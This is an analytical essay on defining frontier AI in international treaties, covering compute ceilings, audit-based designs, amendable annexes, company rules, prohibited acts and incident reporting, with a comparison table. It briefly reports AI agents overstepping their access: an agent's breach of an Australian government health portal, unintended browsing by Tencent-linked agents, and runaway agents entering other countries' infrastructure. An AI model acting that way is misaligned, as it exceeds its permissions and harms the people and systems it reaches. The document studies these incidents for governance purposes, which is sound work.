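The leader would therefore want a higher ceiling. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the leader could keep growing for about 26 months, and the follower wouldn't catch up for nearly four years. But the ceiling would still restrain the leader alone for 20 months, because that period depends only on the size of its initial advantage. The follower would prefer a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would stop the leader immediately and leave the follower room to grow tenfold.

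These preferences could change if the treaty let states keep the models they already had. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader could keep using its existing model, while the follower could never train one as large. The leader might then favour a very low ceiling, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date suited the states that already had nuclear weapons. The follower would insist on at least 10²⁷ FLOP. A clause about existing models can thus reverse whether each state wants a higher or lower ceiling, even though both still count compute the same way.

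Equal compute wouldn't necessarily give the two states equally capable models either. Suppose the leader's training methods are a year ahead, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. The leader would get as much from 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP as the follower would from about 5.7 × 10²⁷. The follower might ask for a higher ceiling to make up the difference, and the leader might object that it had paid for the research.

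That argument is about fairness, which fits Gallie's theory much better than "frontier" does. He counted social justice among his contested concepts and thought people described it in two main ways. Some hold that individuals should receive what they merit, and others that cooperation should provide a worthwhile life for everyone who takes part. The leader can appeal to merit and the follower to a fair distribution of the benefits, even if both read the definition correctly and accept all the measurements.

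A state far behind both of them could scale up its training runs for years before the ceiling directly limited it. If its largest run had used 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need about five and a half years to reach 2 × 10²⁷, even at the same rate of growth. Until then, it would probably care more about whether the treaty made chips harder to buy than about the ceiling.

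## Forms an international definition could take

A treaty on dangerous AI could set a fixed limit on training, or use a threshold only to decide which models need testing. It could put the numbers in an annex that officials update. It could also regulate companies instead of models, ban particular acts, or ask governments to warn each other about incidents. Each design needs a definition, though not always of frontier AI.

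### A ceiling in the treaty text

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

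| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector has to show only that the training run was too large, and a government can't defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose.

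Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or short, less precise ones, so a developer might switch formats to lower its total count of operations. To prevent this, the draft has officials count either the operations actually performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

A limit on total operations is hard to enforce if people can train models in secret, so the draft also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them would reach the banned amount after

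10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. They would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, however, so a small laboratory could easily skip the approval stage without anyone noticing.

The ceiling is one-hundredth of the American threshold for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, used four and five times the permitted training computation. They defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities and that a limit set too high could be fatal.

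Other proposals motivated by similar fears set very different thresholds. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, gives an example that requires registration above 10²⁵ FLOP and sets a ban above 10²⁷. It also caps the speed at which anyone may run a model at about what 100,000 H100s can do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and found that only four specified thresholds. It lists the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP. These two bans differ by a factor of 100, which suggests that the choice of threshold depends more on how much risk the drafters will accept than on measurements of where danger starts.

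The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods and allow medium-sized training runs to use only approved techniques. Their reason is that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. They expect this to be controversial and admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also bring back the vagueness that a numerical threshold was meant to remove, because officials would have to judge which papers advance AI towards superintelligence.

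Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also concede that the United States would have to give up its lead and that neither government currently wants the agreement.

Numerical limits are common in treaties because they prevent arguments over the meaning of words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The limit didn't prevent arguments over measurement, though. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, while seismologists disagreed about how to convert the size of a tremor into the size of an explosion.

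Distillation would cause a similar dispute. Aguirre adds the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total, so System B would count as 5.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft refer to the training run itself, which would put B exactly at the ceiling but not over it. Inspectors could still refuse to approve B, or officials could leave distillation off the list of approved techniques.

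### Thresholds that lead to an evaluation

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. A compute threshold would determine which models need oversight. Auditors would then examine each of these models, the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable".

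This design allows large models if they pass, which makes it easier for companies and governments to accept than a ceiling. But the compute threshold only determines which models are assessed. Whether a model passes depends on what counts as "unacceptable", so the parties could agree on the threshold and still disagree about every model above it.

Evaluators can't settle such disagreements on their own, because a model's score can depend heavily on how they test it. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI institute has said its tests can't certify a model as safe.

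They also cite an argument by Luca Righetti that the two possible results of a test deserve different amounts of trust. A model that can't answer hard questions about viruses probably can't help anyone make one, but a model that answers them well may still be no use to a novice in a laboratory. Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose 5 percent of the tested models are really dangerous, and the test flags 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

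(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 20 percent,

while only about one in 300 unflagged models is dangerous.

A treaty would have to specify what happens to a flagged model. A test result that is wrong four times out of five would be enough to pause development if the developer had to prove safety, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil prefer, but not if the institutes had to prove danger. Righetti proposes designing tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial in which novices attempt the steps of making a weapon. Those trials are slow, so in practice many cases would be decided by who has the burden of proof.

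The choice of evaluators also matters. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If a network had only those members, China would probably not accept its order to stop training a model. If Chinese evaluators joined with an equal say, the treaty would need a rule for split decisions, and its effect would depend heavily on whether a tie meant "continue" or "pause".

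Some proposals have more than two levels. In Tolga Bilge's proposal, only an international laboratory could build models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could build one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors describe their levels in words, as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, which would postpone the argument about numbers until after governments have signed.

### An annex that officials can update

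Postponing that argument is normal in a framework convention. Governments first agree on principles and institutions and add detailed duties later. In 1985, for example, they agreed to protect the ozone layer, and two years later they set limits on particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thinks it is too late to halt AI development because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. He wants institutions that can set limits and common standards, and compared them to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that coordinates telecommunications.

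A framework convention could define frontier AI in an annex that the parties can amend more easily than the main text. Two existing treaties show how this can work.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by adopting an "adjustment". A proposal must be circulated six months before the parties meet, and they first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. The original protocol only required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals. An adjustment in 1990 required a complete phase-out, and another in 1992 moved the deadline forward to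 1996.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments had to use this slower process in 2016 to add HFCs, a family of refrigerants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of chemicals. Its director-general has 60 days to assess a proposal, and the executive council then has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If the council recommends acceptance and no country objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. The process can therefore take up to 14 months even when no country objects. A single objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

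| | Montreal Protocol adjustment | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Limits and deadlines for listed chemicals | Technical details, including the lists | Compute limits, cluster sizes and restricted research |
| Can one country block it? | No | No, but it can force a vote | Yes, if it is the US or China |
| Speed | About a year | Up to 14 months, or longer after an objection | Immediate in an emergency |

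Both older procedures may be too slow for AI. The first proposal to list Novichok nerve agents came in October 2018, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about sixfold in 20 months. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body make a threshold change that takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days. The United States and China would both have to approve keeping it longer.

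That double veto would protect each country from a change designed to hurt it. But it would also leave the old limit in force whenever they disagreed, and that limit would permit more capable models as methods improved. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule in advance. For example, the limit might start at 10²⁵ FLOP and fall by two-thirds each year, to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions. The limit would then tighten during a deadlock, which would give a country that wanted to keep training a reason to negotiate.

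A broader group of countries could hold the power instead. A version of the Montreal rule might require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. With only two or three states in the first group, this would resemble a veto for each, though the other countries would at least have a vote. Rivals seem less likely to accept a central authority like the European Commission, which can change the EU's threshold through delegated acts. The UN's scientific panel on AI could advise on the numbers, but the UN set it up to provide evidence, not to prescribe policy.

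Under the Montreal procedure, the parties can change the limits on a listed chemical far more easily than they can add another chemical. If an AI treaty worked the same way, its drafters would have to choose at the start which measures to list. If the treaty allowed easy changes only to the number of FLOP, the parties would need a full amendment to start counting the computation models use to answer questions. The drafters could prevent this by listing several measures in the first version, even if some had no limit yet.

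Critics of this approach doubt that governments would ever fill in the details. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points to cyber security, where a UN expert group first met in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The article argues that AI's abilities change every few months. Supporters can point to faster examples, such as the International Energy Agency (mentioned in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*), which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But that agency's founders were mostly allies with a common problem, so it is a weak guide to what the United States and China could do.

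### Rules for companies

A treaty could require each government to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, which would avoid classifying the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends focusing regulation on developers because the usual approaches, rules for models and rules for uses, both face serious objections. Rules for uses can be even more burdensome than rules for models, although they are meant to leave developers free to experiment.

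A test based on a company's total activity is harder to evade than one applied to each model separately. Suppose a developer trains ten models a year with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Every model is below the American threshold, but the company has used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. A rule that applied above 10²⁶ FLOP a year would cover the company and could require it to manage the risks of everything it makes, including small distilled models.

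But if an outside company distilled System B for about a million dollars, the rule would cover neither the company nor B. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company-based rule could miss small firms like this one.

A treaty threshold of $1 billion in spending would favour developers in countries where engineers and electricity are cheap, because work that costs $1 billion elsewhere could cost them $500 million and fall below the threshold. A compute threshold would be fairer in this respect. Neither threshold would cover a government laboratory unless the treaty defined "company" to include public bodies, which defence ministries would probably resist.

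### Prohibited acts

Some proposals name acts that everyone should avoid. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made one about biological weapons. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to agree on international red lines for frontier development, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The countries would enforce safety requirements by making access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits.

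Biological weapons are a natural place to start, because they are already banned. Governments would add very little to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by promising not to make such weapons with AI, since it already covers weapons that AI helped to design. A new agreement would be more useful if governments promised to stop private developers from helping others make the weapons. The UN Security Council imposed a similar duty in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

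To carry out that duty, a government would need to know which models give dangerous help, and how much help is too much. Although the act is easy to name, preventing it requires a capability threshold, and testing models against one is difficult. A treaty could let each country choose its own threshold, but the strictest countries would then gain little, because a terrorist could download a model from the most lenient country.

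Trump and Xi's understanding about military decisions also concerns acts. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. This wording avoids questions about compute or benchmarks and would apply to a simple program as well as to System E. But "major" has no agreed meaning. Launching a nuclear missile is plainly major, while shooting down an approaching drone may not be. Commanders would probably most like to automate actions between those extremes.

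### A shared definition of an incident

Governments could also agree to report AI incidents to each other. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, has urged them to agree on what counts as an incident. Officials need such a definition to know when they must use the communication channel that the United States and China announced in September.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

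Triolo's trigger is much broader, because an agent can break into many computers without hurting anyone. This trigger would also produce many more messages, but a warning may be most valuable before any harm occurs. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worries that neither government could assure the other that a runaway agent in its infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack.

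The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks offer a possible compromise. Officials ask whether an outbreak has serious effects, is unusual, may spread abroad, or may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these four criteria are met, they must notify the organisation within 24 hours. Under an AI version, officials might ask whether an event caused serious harm, whether the system did something its operator didn't intend, whether the event affected another country, and whether another government could mistake it for an attack.

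| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's focus on serious harm | Two of the four AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent breaks into a Chinese company's server but damages nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital in the agent's own country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies the weights of a leading model | No | Not yet | Unclear |
| A Chinese company's agents browse a foreign map service in unintended ways | Only if they lacked permission | No | Probably |

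The last row resembles a real case from October 2026, when investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent acknowledged some unintended browsing but found no evidence of deliberate targeting. A government might reasonably consider this too trivial for an urgent message to a rival, even though it meets two of the criteria.

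Triolo pointed out that each country first needs its own system to make companies report incidents. Even an established system can miss incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Officials can share over a hotline only what they have heard, so its usefulness would depend heavily on these domestic rules.

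An incident definition is politically easier to accept than a ceiling, because neither country has to give up any model. It also gives governments a reason to share facts that could later help them choose a threshold. But a government that hides an incident keeps an advantage over one that reports honestly, unless the other side finds out.

### Where the talks stand

By late November 2026, governments had agreed to talk about AI safety in several places, but none of these talks had produced a definition of the systems to restrict.

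When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control. Finland and Norway nevertheless led a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models. More than 20 countries and the EU signed at first, without the United States, China or India. By November, 32 countries had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* (2026).

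On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop it within a year. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

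The framework would fall short of the treaty Singapore has in mind. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation, and would help countries build their own safety institutions. The summit left out military uses. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A voluntary framework can function with a loose definition, which may let countries start work sooner, but the summit therefore did little to resolve the harder question of whom a binding rule would cover.

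France has gathered support for a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets. If enough countries required this, they could influence American and Chinese developers without waiting for either government to act, but only on products sold abroad.

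The UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit (WAM, *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety*, 2026). The panel could help governments agree on the evidence even if they choose different limits.

The American and Chinese talks are also at an early stage. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. No public account of the meeting seems to define an incident or set a threshold for reporting one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the meeting that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits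 Times.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The full UN General Assembly usually votes on its committees' resolutions that month, which would include October's on autonomous weapons. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. In 2027, governments are due to meet at an AI summit in Geneva in June and at the UN's second global dialogue on AI governance, in New York. Guterres's one-year target falls in November.

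### The five test systems

The table compares the main definitions and designs. The row for the draft ceiling shows how it would apply if somebody wanted to train each model after the agreement took effect. The row for the conditional treaty uses an assumed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A framework convention has no row because its results would depend entirely on the annex.

| Definition or design | A, the leading model | B, distilled from A | C, biological design | D, the leader of two years ago | E, the military copy of A |
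|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds the best models | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear | No | Yes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, as in three American states | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Yes, but the ministry has no duties |
| EU systemic risk | Yes | Uncertain | No | Presumed | No |
| Dangerous capability, as in Biden's order | Yes | If it has enough parameters | No | If it can do the tasks | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm, under SB 53's main rules | Yes | Probably not | No | No | In part |
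| General purpose criterion | Depends on intent | Depends on intent | Depends on intent | Depends on intent | Depends on intent |
| Draft ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Needs approval | Needs approval | Banned | Banned, because A is |
| Conditional treaty | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless exempt |
| Rules for large companies | Yes | If a large company made it | If a large company made it | Yes, but others hold copies | No, unless ministries count |
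| Prohibited acts | If used for one | If used for one | If used for one | If used for one | The same, unless exempt |
| Shared definition of an incident | If involved in one | If involved in one | If involved in one | If involved in one | If the ministry reports it |

Every approach that sorts models in advance covers System A, so disagreements about definitions are mostly about the other four systems. The draft ceiling is the only approach in the table certain to require approval for System C before anyone trains it. It does so by setting a very low threshold and dropping the requirement that a model be general-purpose, which would also subject many harmless models to inspection.

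Compute thresholds tend to miss system B, and definitions that compare a system with the best models miss system D. A capability threshold could cover both, but only if the evaluators had access to the models and trusted the same tests. Incident reports and bans on acts can reach all five systems, including C, but only after somebody has misused a system or lost control of it, which may be too late if the misuse involves an engineered virus.

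The results for E depend mainly on exemptions. Two governments could agree on every number in an annex but disagree about whether the annex applies to their armed forces.
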